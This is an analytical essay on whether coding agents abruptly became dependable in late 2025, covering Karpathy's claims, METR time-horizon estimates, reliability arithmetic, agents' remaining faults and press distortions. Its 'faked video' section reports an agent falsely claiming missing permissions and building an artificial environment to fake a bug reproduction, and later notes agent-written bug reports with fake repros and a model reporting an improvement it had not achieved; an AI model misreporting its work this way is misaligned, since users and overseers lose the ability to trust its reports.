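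OpenAI released GPT-5.1 to developers with two new tools, one for editing files by listing the changes and one for running commands. Anthropic updated Claude Code on the same day it released Opus 4.5. After the update, Claude Code asked questions first and wrote its plan into a file that the user could correct before it began coding.

Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.5 scored 70 percent on a test of online research on its own, and 85 percent with a combination of context management, memory and helper agents. This was not a coding test, but the 15-point difference is several times the gain on SWE-bench Verified between one model and the next, which supports Raschka's view that the harness matters a great deal.

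In practice, improvements to the model and to its harness are getting hard to separate. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. A programmer who switched from the old model to the new one got both improvements at once and could not have told which one fixed a given bug.

### How a small gain can feel like a break

In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) describes the November models as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". This is plausible because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task.

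Suppose a task takes 100 steps, every step has to succeed, and the steps succeed or fail independently. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. For the last column of the table, suppose also that the task takes the programmer an hour by hand. Delegating it takes the programmer half an hour to write the request and check the result, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the task by hand.

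| Reliability per step | 100-step tasks completed | Length of task completed half the time | Programmer's average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 68 minutes |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps | 54 minutes |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 36 minutes |

The difference between 99 and 99.5 percent is too small to notice in a single step, but over the whole task it turns an agent that adds eight minutes to the programmer's work into one that saves six. A programmer who tried the first agent would call it "net unhelpful", as Karpathy did in October, and go back to writing code by hand. With the second, it makes sense to delegate nearly every task of this kind, so the programmer's habits can reverse within weeks even though the model has only halved its errors.

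The break-even point depends on the person and the job. Someone who can specify and check a task in ten minutes already comes out ahead with the first agent, while someone who must read every line may need the third. This would explain why Ronacher was hands-off in June 2025 and Karpathy only in December, even though neither was wrong about the tools.

There is a little evidence of gains on the necessary scale. One early customer told Anthropic that Opus 4.5 made 50 to 75 percent fewer malformed tool calls and errors caught by build and code-checking tools. If an agent got each step right 99 percent of the time, cutting its errors by that much would raise the share of 100-step tasks it completes from 37 percent to between 61 and 78 percent. But the figure comes from one company, quoted in Anthropic's announcement, and an agent is told about these errors and can often fix them.

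### What changes if the agent can repair its errors

The calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the task. But the agent that fixed the page count got a step wrong and still finished, so success depends on the share of errors that the agent doesn't correct.

If an agent gets 5 percent of steps wrong and repairs none of its errors, it completes fewer than 1 in 100 of the 100-step tasks. If it notices and repairs 80 percent of its errors, an average of one uncorrected error remains per hundred steps, and it completes 37 percent of the tasks, the same as the agent in the first row of the table. It completes 61 percent if it repairs 90 percent of its errors, and 90 percent if it repairs 98 percent. All these agents are equally good at getting a step right the first time, so an improvement in noticing and fixing mistakes can look from outside like a large increase in intelligence, though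 the repairs take a few extra steps.

An agent can fix a mistake only if something reveals it. A failing test does, but every test may pass when the agent has misunderstood the request, such as when the owner wanted the last product moved to the first page and the agent made a different change. Such errors also break the assumption that each step fails independently. One misunderstanding at step 3 can spoil the next 50 steps, while a task without one may run smoothly to the end. Steps therefore tend to succeed or fail together, and the share of finished tasks falls more slowly with task length than the table implies.

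### What METR measured

METR's time horizons are the best available check on whether the models jumped. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then has each model try each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time:

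chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. The horizon does not measure how much time the model saves a working programmer, which METR studied in separate trials with developers.

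METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, then its highest estimate for any model. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. To help show whether there was a jump, the third column gives the horizons the winter's models would have had if the horizon had doubled at exactly that rate from the middle of March 2025. The last two measurements are METR's figures as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

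| Model | Released | Steady doubling predicts | METR estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 7.8 hours | about 12 hours |

The two models released before Karpathy changed his mind are almost exactly on the trend line. Opus 4.6 is the only one that might be above it, and it came out after he had reported the switch to 80 percent agent coding. The fit looks slightly better than it should because METR's rate for the whole period is partly based on these same models, but a large jump in November or December should still have shown up as a gap between the models and the line.

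The pace had increased much earlier. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, compared tenfold annual growth with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR found in November. The post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds an acceleration and links it to the first reasoning models of 2024, which came out of the new training. It warns that the speedup may be confined to programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check.

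### How much could the measurements miss?

METR's estimates are uncertain enough that they could miss a real jump. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is 11 times the lower, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the rate METR measures. A result twice what the trend predicts, or half, would fall well inside that interval.

METR did not believe the upper end of its estimate for Opus 4.5. It explained in the announcement copied in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* that its suite had too few long tasks to rule out high values. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, METR added longer tasks and estimated 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates mostly fell within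 the old intervals, and the one for Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was less settled. It was 14 and a half hours in February and later fell to about 12.

How much the models improved depends more on the success rate required than on the choice of tasks. Opus 4.5 completed tasks 80 percent of the time only up to a length of 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By that standard, the model most often credited with the change had barely improved on its predecessors, which counts against the idea that agents suddenly became dependable.

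Together, the two figures also show that METR's curve is very flat, implying that Opus 4.5 would complete about 72 percent of tasks that take a person one hour and 43 percent of those that take eight. If the chance of a fatal error were constant for each minute of work, as the simple model assumes, the figures would be 87 and 32 percent. Some short tasks must therefore be hard for Opus 4.5 for reasons that have little to do with length, and some long ones must be easy. A commenter on the LessWrong page noted that Opus 4.5 had solved about half of the tasks of 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those of 2 to 4 hours, and that failures on tasks of under a minute may have lowered its 80 percent figure. Programmers that winter would have formed very different opinions of the model depending on which tasks they happened to give it, since it could complete some long tasks and fail at some that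 take a person half an hour.

By late 2026, METR had new, harder tasks, and public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. The one-hour horizon from March 2025 was measured on different tasks, so the two figures should not be treated as a single trend.

One result does suggest a change in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to that October, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even if the estimate is right, it describes faster progress rather than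 a sudden jump. After two months at double speed, a company is two months ahead of where it would have been, which is hardly enough to make tools that didn't work start working.

### November, December, and who noticed when

Perhaps the tools had been good enough for a while and people found out over the holidays. Karpathy's post of 26 December, about everything he had failed to combine over the past year, suggests this. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, calls the timing of the November releases convenient because he and many others spent December tinkering with the new tools, and "by January we were ready to use them for our actual work". For example, he added to his post *GPT-5.2* (2025) on 14 December that GPT-5.2, running in Codex, had translated a complex Python library into JavaScript in nearly four hours without any help from him.

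Late discovery cannot be the whole explanation, because people who already knew the tools noticed a difference too. Claude Code was nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out. Willison had tried it but had to correct it too often to make it his daily tool. With the new model, the default result was "generally the right thing". Paul Ford, a writer and former head of a software firm, had found Claude Code helpful all along, and wrote in the New York Times that "in November it suddenly got much better". The data scientist Max Woolf, a sceptic until he tried the agents at length, called Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models only months older. All three men recorded these impressions in 2026, after the idea of a November turning point had spread, but beginners' surprise probably doesn't explain them.

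Wider access to the best models probably made the step feel larger than it was. The best available model may have improved at its usual pace, but ordinary subscribers saw a bigger improvement because they moved to it at once from a weaker model. A customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.5 said that earlier Opus models had been the best available but "cost prohibitive". With Opus 4.5, Anthropic lowered the price, removed the special limits on using Opus, and raised the overall limits for its more expensive subscriptions, so that these customers could use Opus about as much as they had used the weaker Sonnet. OpenAI made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the default in Codex on the day of its release.

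Willison's date of November fits the releases better than Karpathy's December, though Willison didn't see the change clearly at first. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, he complained in the title of his post that evaluating new models was becoming "increasingly difficult", and he later said that the news from November took a while to become clear. On 4 January he credited "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November", though GPT-5.2 had come out in December. By September he was naming Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 instead. Willison tests nearly every release and still misremembered the month, so Karpathy's December is close enough, especially if he means the month when he had time to try things.

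In his post of 24 November 2026, Willison counted two more turning points. The second came in June and July with Claude Fable 5 and what he calls Fable-class models, which can solve a problem by brute force once somebody defines the goal and supplies the tools. For example, he gave two such models five microphones to find a mysterious beep in a room full of boxes, and they located the source to within about 40 centimetres. The third came in September and October, in 3D modelling and games. Willison had told an audience in September that designing a game people enjoy was still a human skill. He then asked Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game a lot more fun, and the model did so by playtesting and rebalancing it for 12 hours.

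Three breaks in a year fit a steady improvement that passed one threshold after another, first for everyday bugs, then for open-ended problems, then for games. A single leap in late 2025 would not explain the later two. Willison was using Fable 5.2 to get through problems he had put off for years, but could not yet decide whether it was a fourth turning point or "just another incremental improvement".

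## What did agents still get wrong?

In his notes of 26 January 2026, Karpathy wrote that the trouble with coding agents was now errors of judgement rather than syntax errors, the misplaced brackets and misspelled names that stop a program from starting. Programs with errors of judgement ran without any sign of trouble, so a person had to look for the mistakes.

### The faults in the January notes

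Karpathy's main complaint was that agents made assumptions on his behalf and did not check them. If the owner of the online shop asks for a discount for returning customers, it is unclear whether that includes someone who ordered once and sent everything back. An agent with this fault assumes it does and bases both the code and the tests on that assumption. All the tests pass, and the shop gives the discount to people who returned everything they bought.

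Other faults on the list made such an assumption harder to discover. Agents did not ask for clarification or admit confusion. They did not point out contradictions in his instructions, explain alternatives to their approach, or object to bad ideas, and they agreed with him too readily.

He also found the code bloated. *Karpathy's Claude Code Field Notes* (Jason Guo, 2026) retells his example of an agent that wrote 1,000 lines for an inefficient and fragile feature, then cut them to 100 after a single sentence of guidance. The agent could evidently write the short version, but a person had to suspect that one existed. Agents also changed or deleted comments and code unrelated to the task. Deleting a comment does not affect any test, but the comment may have been the only record of why a strange-looking line is there.

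As an example of the unchecked assumptions, Jason Guo describes an agent that assumes a file exists and leaves out error handling. Karpathy had complained of the opposite in October, when agents filled nanochat with safeguards he did not want. In both cases, the agent guesses what kind of program the user is writing instead of asking.

For code that mattered, Karpathy kept the agents' windows on the left of his screen and a full code editor on the right, and advised others to "watch them like a hawk". By March he admired working with ten agents at once, which makes it hard to watch them that closely.

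### A systems programmer and a ten-year-old

On No Priors, Karpathy said he found the models' jaggedness "really strange". According to the Versolexis transcript, he felt he was talking at the same time to "an extremely brilliant PhD student" who had been a systems programmer all their life and to a 10-year-old. He said such abilities are much more closely coupled in people.

Karpathy said that leading models, when asked for a joke, still tell the same one as three or four years ago, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up. Yet the same models, he said, could work for hours on a programming task and "move mountains for you". Sarah Guo objected that people's abilities are uneven too, since someone can be very good at maths and tell terrible jokes. Karpathy agreed, but said people had expected better models to improve at everything automatically. He saw a little of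 that, "but not a satisfying amount".

The agent's failure to write microGPT is more serious than a stale joke, because the models are supposed to be good at programming. MicroGPT's 200 lines of Python include about 50 for the structure of the model, 100 for calculating the gradients and 10 for the optimizer. Karpathy had asked for the simplest possible version. He did not say which model he used or how often he tried. The failure resembles the bloated feature from January, but this time a hint was apparently not enough.

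A score might not have helped much either. Length is easy to measure, so an agent could have shortened the program in a loop like AutoResearch's, with a test to confirm that it still trained a model. But the shortest program is rarely the clearest, and an agent scored on length would probably combine several steps into one line that students couldn't read.

### Why training left these gaps

Karpathy blamed reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which favours work that a program can check. Companies struggle with what he called "softer" things, including what the user had in mind and when to ask a question.

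Clarifying questions show how this could work. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and the more obvious one is right 70 percent of the time. In a training task with nobody there to answer, an agent that stops to ask earns nothing, while an agent that guesses earns a reward seven times in ten. Training therefore teaches it to guess. For the shop's owner the sums come out differently. If answering a question takes one minute and a wrong guess wastes half an hour, guessing costs nine minutes on average. (The numbers are invented, and companies may well train on some tasks in which a simulated user replies.)

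The explanation fits bloat and stray edits less well. A program could have checked for both by counting lines and listing every edit outside the files a task concerns. Agents had these faults anyway, so some of the jaggedness must come from what companies chose to reward rather than what they were able to reward. Karpathy allowed for this when he said that the outcome also depended on what data went into the training. These faults therefore look more fixable than his division into verifiable and unverifiable work suggests.

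### The map with missing states

In November 2026, Karpathy tried a much larger job with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In seven hours, he produced a map project of about 45,000 lines that drew on data from 31 federal agencies, but several states and territories were silently missing.

Karpathy had a stake in the result because he had joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May, planning to build a group that uses Claude to speed up research, as 杨 (2026) reported in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*. His job is a reason to discount his praise of Claude, but it hardly casts doubt on a fault he found in it.

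Missing places are a typical silent error because mapping software still draws a map when data is missing. Programs that combine tables often drop rows without reporting an error. If one agency writes "Virgin Islands" and another "U.S. Virgin Islands", a simple program finds no match and leaves the row out. Few people would notice that a place as small as Guam was missing from the map.

A short program can check each agency's data against a list of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the five inhabited territories, and print any that are missing. A person would then have to judge which gaps are errors, because not every agency collects figures for every territory.

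Silent errors do more damage in longer tasks because later work builds on them. When a test fails, the agent usually repairs the fault within a few steps, so the work lost to visible errors grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. But if one step in a thousand contains an undetected error, and every later step depends on it, the damage grows with the square of the length. A task of *n* steps then has on average *n*/1000 such errors, each with about *n*/2 steps after it, so about *n*²/2000 steps rest on a mistake. That is 0.2 steps in a 20-step task and 20 steps in a 200-step task, a hundredfold increase for a task ten times as long. The growth is slower in real projects because some parts do not depend on each other.

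Reading all the code is not a realistic alternative at this size. At 400 lines an hour, a person would need more than 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to review 45,000 lines produced in seven hours.

### The faked video

An agent can also manufacture evidence that its work is right. Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking Codex to find which change between two dates had introduced a bug in a program's user interface. Codex first named a change from outside those dates, then one or two that were obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one. It said it had written a test that confirmed this last answer.

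Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal browser, with the whole system running. Codex falsely replied that it lacked the permissions and offered a video from an automated browser instead. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. It was convincing, but something felt wrong, so Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to produce the failure.

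Luu dates this to the middle of 2025 and thinks the model was GPT-5.0 or 5.1. Both came out before December, so the case is not evidence of what agents did after the threshold Karpathy described. But similar complaints continued. Willison quotes Ronacher as writing in May 2026 that people were filing agent-written bug reports against Pi, an open-source coding agent, with confident guesses about the cause and "fake-minimal repros" (repros are steps for reproducing a bug). Ronacher put much of the blame on bad prompting. He asked people to report only what they had seen themselves: the command they ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error. In Epoch AI's test that autumn, Fable 5 reported an improvement that its method had not achieved.

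### Testing instead of reading

Luu's remedy was to test much more, using random inputs, a method known as fuzzing. The programmer writes a rule that must always hold, and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. For the online shop, the rule could be that every product appears on exactly one page and that no page is empty.

The agent first tried to fix the missing product by adding one to the number of pages, which breaks that rule whenever the number of products is a multiple of ten. A programmer who tested this fix only with the 21 products from the complaint would have seen it pass. A test that tried fifty random numbers of products would miss the mistake only about once in 200 runs.

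Luu learned this approach at Centaur, a small processor maker where nobody reviewed code by default and almost nobody wrote tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for about 20 designers and 20 test engineers. A fifth of the machines repeated tests that had once found a bug, and the rest ran new ones. By Luu's account, the company spent about 55 percent of its effort on testing and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu estimates that typical software companies, which rely on review, ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person. Luu therefore does not accept that dropping human review is the riskier choice.

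The comparison comes from one former employee, and a processor has an exact specification of what each instruction must do, while no such specification exists for a returning customer. Luu has heard many versions of this objection and has since tried the method on every kind of software that people said it wouldn't suit, and it worked each time. But somebody still has to think of the rule that a random test checks. No amount of random data would have revealed the missing states to a tester who never required all of them to be present.

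Agents do not yet supply good rules on their own. As of June 2026, Luu found that fuzzers written by agents caught real, often serious bugs within minutes but missed basic things that a hasty human would have covered. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, described agents' ordinary tests as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Karpathy's explanation does not readily account for this weakness, because a machine can easily grade a test by planting a bug and checking whether the test finds it. Luu had heard that models improve at whatever people build training tasks for, and wondered whether anyone would buy such tasks for testing.

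To catch false alarms, Luu has several agents independently try to reproduce each reported bug, gives some of them a contrarian personality, and has them examine both the video and the code that made it. That last check would probably have exposed the fake. The set-up seems to matter at least as much as the model. The programmer Dennis Snell told Luu about a day spent sorting real vulnerabilities from a lot of rubbish in reports from Mythos, an Anthropic model that was not then publicly available. Luu, using a model that was probably weaker, was finding a steady stream of real bugs, with no known false reports.

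| Fault | Why the work looked fine | A check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess about returning customers | The agent's tests contained the same guess | The owner writes a few test cases, or reads a list of the agent's assumptions |
| 1,000 lines for a 100-line feature | The feature worked | A request for a simpler version |
| Deleted comment | Comments do not affect tests | A search of the diff for edits outside the task |
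| Missing states and territories | The map drew without an error | A comparison with the list of 56 names |
| Faked video of a bug | The agent had built the environment in the video | A run in the real environment |

### "Coding is solved"

Karpathy never claimed that agents had solved programming. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, came closer when he said "coding is solved" at the Sequoia event where Karpathy spoke in April, according to Studdert (2026) in *What Boris Cherny's "coding is solved" statement means for learners*. Cherny also said he had written no code by hand in 2026 and shipped dozens of pull requests a day from his phone.

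*Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026), the best-known reply, came out on 26 September. It argues that writing code was never the main expense, because most of the cost of serious software lies in maintenance, reliability and security. Its central argument is that a person has to answer for the software because a company cannot punish an AI, and that nobody can answer for something they do not understand.

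Ewerlöf concludes that how closely people need to read code depends on how much harm a failure would do, how far it could spread and how soon somebody would notice. Personal software, prototypes and throwaway automation can go unread, but software for hospitals, banks and power plants can't. Code for cyberattacks can also go unread, because the attacker directs the risk at somebody else. Most of Karpathy's own projects are the kind that can go unread, so he and Ewerlöf disagree less than their headlines suggest.

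Ewerlöf expects programming to be among the last kinds of work that current models take over, because a computer rejects faulty logic however confident its author is. Karpathy thinks the models became good at programming for that same reason, since they can learn from each rejection. The past year's evidence favours Karpathy. But Ewerlöf also says the feedback loop continues until the errors are "solved or hidden", and the faked video is an example of a hidden error.

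The essay reached second place on Hacker News and had 476 comments within three days, a response Ewerlöf describes as overwhelmingly positive. Votes there reflect how programmers feel about the essay but don't measure how often agents fail.

Capella Sánchez (2026) argued the other side six days later in *Writing code by hand is over, forever*. The team at Filestage, a software company, went from about 200 merged pull requests a month to about 300, with no increase in bug reports. If the pull requests are of similar size, that is about a third fewer reported bugs per change. This is evidence that agents can work on an existing product without filling it with bugs, at least in a team that kept its usual safeguards. But customers report only the bugs they notice, and they may never notice an error such as a report that leaves out Guam.

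Mastykarz (2026) takes a middle position in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, accepting that agents can increasingly turn a well-specified problem into working code but arguing that specifying the problem is the hard part. In a large organisation, a request to add a button raises questions about which team owns that part of the code, what security rules apply, and why nobody added the button before. The answers are often in people's heads, so a model that seems magical on a weekend project may be merely helpful at work. An agent that guesses at missing answers will do the most damage on projects where the most information is missing.

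### Which faults had eased by late 2026?

Flattery was the first of these faults to ease, at least in Claude. Karpathy listed it in January, but by March he thought Anthropic had adjusted it "fairly well". Agents were also not as hopeless at goals that are hard to measure. When Willison asked Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game more fun, it played the game repeatedly to get something it could measure. Filestage's figures suggest that some teams had ordinary, visible bugs under control.

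Agents still made unchecked assumptions. The missing states are an example of this fault, which topped Karpathy's list in January, but they came from a model several generations newer and occurred in a far larger program. Bloat still alarmed Karpathy in April. Agents also still failed to ask questions, despite at least one attempt to fix this in the harness. Claude Code had been asking questions before planning a job since November 2025, yet Karpathy made the complaint in both January and March.

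microGPT can no longer settle whether agents have learned to simplify. Karpathy has published his version, so a newer model that writes a 200-line program of the same kind may simply have seen the answer.

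## How did programmers and the press respond?

The best-known programmers who answered Karpathy's February post agreed that coding agents had improved but disagreed about which kinds of work had changed. Others wanted to see finished software before they believed any of his claim. News sites mostly repeated the claim without testing it, and several stated it more strongly than he had.

### Two who saw the same change

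David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, fully agreed. In a reply to him, Karpathy praised Omarchy, Hansson's ready-made version of the Linux operating system, and hoped that agents would "dramatically lower the barrier to working with Linux", according to gu-log. Much of the work on the camera dashboard had involved Linux.

Hansson was still enthusiastic in the summer of 2026. "We have seen decades of progress happen in the last nine months", he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, where he describes his feelings about it as pure joy. He and Fridman had last talked 13 months earlier, in the summer of 2025, so his nine months began around November of that year. His account also supports a turning point in the winter of 2025, though the idea was widely known by the time he spoke.

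Mikhail Parakhin, the chief technology officer of Shopify, also saw the change in December, but not on hard machine-learning work. That exception is consistent with Karpathy's own trouble with nanochat. In April, in Latent Space's *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition*, Parakhin said that "small improvements accumulated into this big change", which he called a phase transition. METR's measurements also support this explanation.

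Parakhin and Karpathy differed more on how to use the agents. Karpathy admired a programmer with ten checkouts and wanted to use as many tokens as he could. Parakhin told Latent Space that running too many agents that don't communicate is "almost useless" compared with running fewer. He prefers to have one agent write the code and a second, ideally with a different model, criticise it before the first tries again. People dislike the wait, but he finds the code much better. He judges a team's spending by how much goes to review compared with writing, and thinks the raw number of tokens is not very informative.

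He also thinks that a good model now writes code with fewer bugs, on average, than a person does, but that more bugs can reach customers because there is so much more code. For example, if agents make a third fewer bugs per thousand lines and a team ships three times as many lines, it ships twice as many bugs.

### Had software engineering changed, or only coding?

Grady Booch, who helped create UML, a standard way of drawing a program's design, replied that coding had changed but software engineering had not. He did not oppose the new tools. In an interview with The Pragmatic Engineer that month, he discussed a third golden age of software engineering and told programmers that "this is the time to soar".

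Osmani (2026) drew the same distinction in *The Factory Model* on the day of Karpathy's post. He wrote that programmers could now start a project that would have taken a weekend three months earlier and check on it half an hour later, a description that also fits the camera dashboard. But he said somebody still had to state the requirements, divide the program into sensible parts, weigh the trade-offs and check whether the result was right. He thought the bottleneck had moved from writing code to checking it.

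One of Osmani's examples is the flaky test, which sometimes fails even when nothing is wrong. Suppose such a test fails in 2 percent of runs. A programmer who runs it ten times a day sees a false alarm about once a working week and learns to ignore it. Forty agents that each run it ten times a day get about eight false alarms daily, and each one may lead an agent to try to fix working code.

Karpathy probably wouldn't have objected to any of this, because his post also said that agents needed judgement, taste and oversight. He and Booch mostly differed over how much of the job these make up, which varies by job. As a hypothetical example, if writing code takes 30 percent of an engineer's week and agents make that part ten times faster, the week's work shrinks by 27 percent. If writing code takes 90 percent of the week, the work shrinks by 81 percent. Someone working alone on side projects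 is much closer to the second case than an engineer at a bank is, so "unrecognizable" could be accurate for the solo programmer but an exaggeration for the bank.

### Work that is hard to test

Rafał Kobyliński reported little gain on interfaces, networking and concurrency. Quick tests reveal little in all three areas. Concurrency means that several parts of a program run at the same time. If two customers of the online shop buy the last lamp in the same fraction of a second, the program may check the stock for both before it lowers the count for either, and so sell the lamp twice. If this happens in one run out of a thousand, an agent that runs the test 20 times has a 98 percent chance of seeing it pass every time. Network faults are also hard to catch, because connections seldom drop on the programmer's own machine. With interfaces, somebody has to look at the result to know whether it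 is any good.

Programmers had described other such cases in January, in the Hacker News discussion of Karpathy's notes, *A few random notes from Claude coding quite a bit* (bigwheels, 2026). One doubted that anybody could write success criteria for a game before playing it. Another said that much of the logic in Unreal Engine games is in diagrams instead of text, and that AI tools couldn't handle them.

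A programmer with the username dzonga said agents made "a mess of everything" on a project that moved data from one system to another and changed its format, even though such work is ordinary and fairly easy to test.

Karpathy used the phrase "holding it wrong" in his answers to doubters. It has been a joke about blaming the customer since 2010, when Steve Jobs told iPhone owners with poor reception to avoid gripping the phone in a certain way. The answer has the same weakness as "skill issue". One commenter in bigwheels's thread was already tired of it after reviewing a lot of buggy AI code at work and being told that the colleagues responsible didn't know how to use AI properly.

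Karpathy could have given a better answer by citing his own post, which said that agents did best on well-specified tasks with testable results. Kobyliński's three areas mostly fall outside that description, so the report supports Karpathy's caveat more than it weakens his claim.

### Delegation, bottlenecks and "prompters"

Karpathy also discussed the person's role in other replies. In a reply about beginners, he said that people go faster if they can be explicit and know "what is hard and what is easy". In another, he said the goal was to let agents run in longer loops and "remove yourself as the bottleneck", and he added a saying from his time at Tesla, "Every action is error".

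gu-log explains the saying as a rule for assembly lines, where every human touch is a chance for something to go wrong. But Karpathy worked on Autopilot, so it more likely concerned drivers: if the driver has to do something, the car has failed to do it. gu-log also concludes that an agent that has to stop and ask a question is a sign of a bad setup. That is hard to square with Karpathy's complaint, only a month earlier, that agents did not ask enough questions. A person could avoid the conflict by answering every question in the specification before the agent starts, but few people can think of them all in advance.

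He rejected the word "prompters" by pointing to the value of expertise, though he granted that vibe coders were "now able to get somewhere", according to NewsX. His answer defends experts but leaves open whether a few of them will replace teams of hundreds. If each expert can now do more, a company may need fewer of them.

### "What exactly is he actually building?"

The bluntest objection came in the January thread, before the February post. A programmer called hollowturtle quoted Karpathy on his switch from 80 percent manual coding to 80 percent agents, and asked what Karpathy was building with them and where it was. Another user called the question "trivially answerable". hollowturtle replied that he had followed almost every tutorial on Karpathy's YouTube channel and still did not know which weekend project had led to such claims.

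hollowturtle described himself as a heavy user of language models. Another critic, crystal_revenge, had worked extensively in AI and thought it extremely useful. This critic's complaint was that people who are asked to show what they have built either produce another half-working web app or can't show anything.

The criticism was reasonable in January, but by the end of March Karpathy had answered it more fully. He had published the prompt for his dashboard, and anyone could download AutoResearch or run the faster nanochat. But the dashboard and Dobby were private, and none of these projects was a product with paying customers, which is probably what the critics had in mind.

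If programmers everywhere had become much more productive, there should also have been more software. Osmani reports that new websites were up 40 percent in a year, new iPhone apps nearly 50 percent, and code uploads to GitHub from the United States 35 percent. However, he writes that these figures had been flat until late 2024, so the growth began about a year before the change Karpathy describes. He also warns that more software is not necessarily better software.

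In January, Karpathy predicted a "slopacolypse" for 2026, with masses of "almost right, but not quite" code on GitHub, The Decoder reported. He also expected plenty of "AI hype productivity theater" alongside the real improvements. A rise in uploads therefore cannot settle the dispute over his claim, since both he and his critics would have predicted it.

He did not answer the objection about maintenance. Dax Raad, the creator of OpenCode, warned that agents lower a team's standards for what it ships, discourage people from tidying up old code, and don't make teams faster, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. OpenCode is a coding agent, so Raad had reason to say the opposite. The chief technology officer of Sentry, whose product tracks software errors, observed that agents made projects easy to start but later slowed them down with bloated code.

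Building a dashboard in half an hour does not address that objection. Nobody could have addressed it well in February 2026, because code from the new agents was at most three months old, and Karpathy could have acknowledged this.

hollowturtle had also asked why anyone should let an agent write 1,000 lines and then cut them to 100, when a programmer could write the 100 lines by hand and have a model help with the tests. For a programmer who already knows what the 100 lines should look like, this is a very good question. Karpathy had reached the same conclusion about nanochat in October, and he never explained what had changed for code of that kind.

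### How the claim changed in the news

The Decoder had already reported Karpathy's claim of a December turning point in January, when it covered his notes from that month. The first version of its article on his February post mistakenly said that agents had barely worked before December 2026, instead of December 2025. The site later corrected the year in the article.

The correction came too late for gentic.news's *AI Agents Cross the Reliability Threshold* (2026), which names The Decoder as its source. On 26 February 2026, it reported that programming had changed fundamentally in "late 2026". It repeated the wrong year when it said that OpenAI had introduced a platform for business agents "just months before the December 2026 reliability threshold". The article also quotes Karpathy as saying "As late as fall 2025, I saw things very differently" and "December changed everything", but neither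 sentence appears in the other accounts of his post. The first closely resembles The Decoder's own remark that Karpathy had held the opposite view as late as October 2025, so the quotations are probably invented.

A change in Karpathy's wording did more harm than the wrong year because it is plausible and so harder to spot. In the text that Willison (2026) copied, Karpathy says, after the warning about asterisks, that agents "basically work". The Decoder wrote that they had become "reliable", and gentic.news changed this to "unprecedented reliability". An agent that succeeds seven times in ten may well "basically work" for someone who checks the results, but it isn't reliable.

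NewsX's 7 March story presented the February post as if it were recent and gave one of the two newer posts its own heading, so a reader could easily mistake all three for a single March announcement. It also started the famous sentence at "Coding agents", which cut the mention of asterisks.

The sentence "It was all hands-free", quoted earlier about the camera dashboard, is probably not Karpathy's either. NewsX attributes it to him, but in Briefly's *The guy who coined vibe coding says AI is making programming 'unrecognizable'*, a digest of Business Insider's report, the reporter uses the words to sum up what the agent did. NewsX most likely took them from there and added the quotation marks. Karpathy did say much the same thing, that the agent had worked without him.

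Bloomberg wrote of a "productivity panic", which also describes Karpathy's nervousness about unused tokens. After the podcast of 20 March, headlines focused on his state of mind. Ma's report for Fortune the next day had "state of psychosis" in its headline and began by describing a psychosis he had "been suffering from". Further down, it quoted his full sentence about trying to work out what was possible and pushing it to the limit, which makes clear that he meant excitement, not illness. Two months later, a profile still mentioned the "state of AI psychosis" and briefly explained it in terms of using a lot of tokens.

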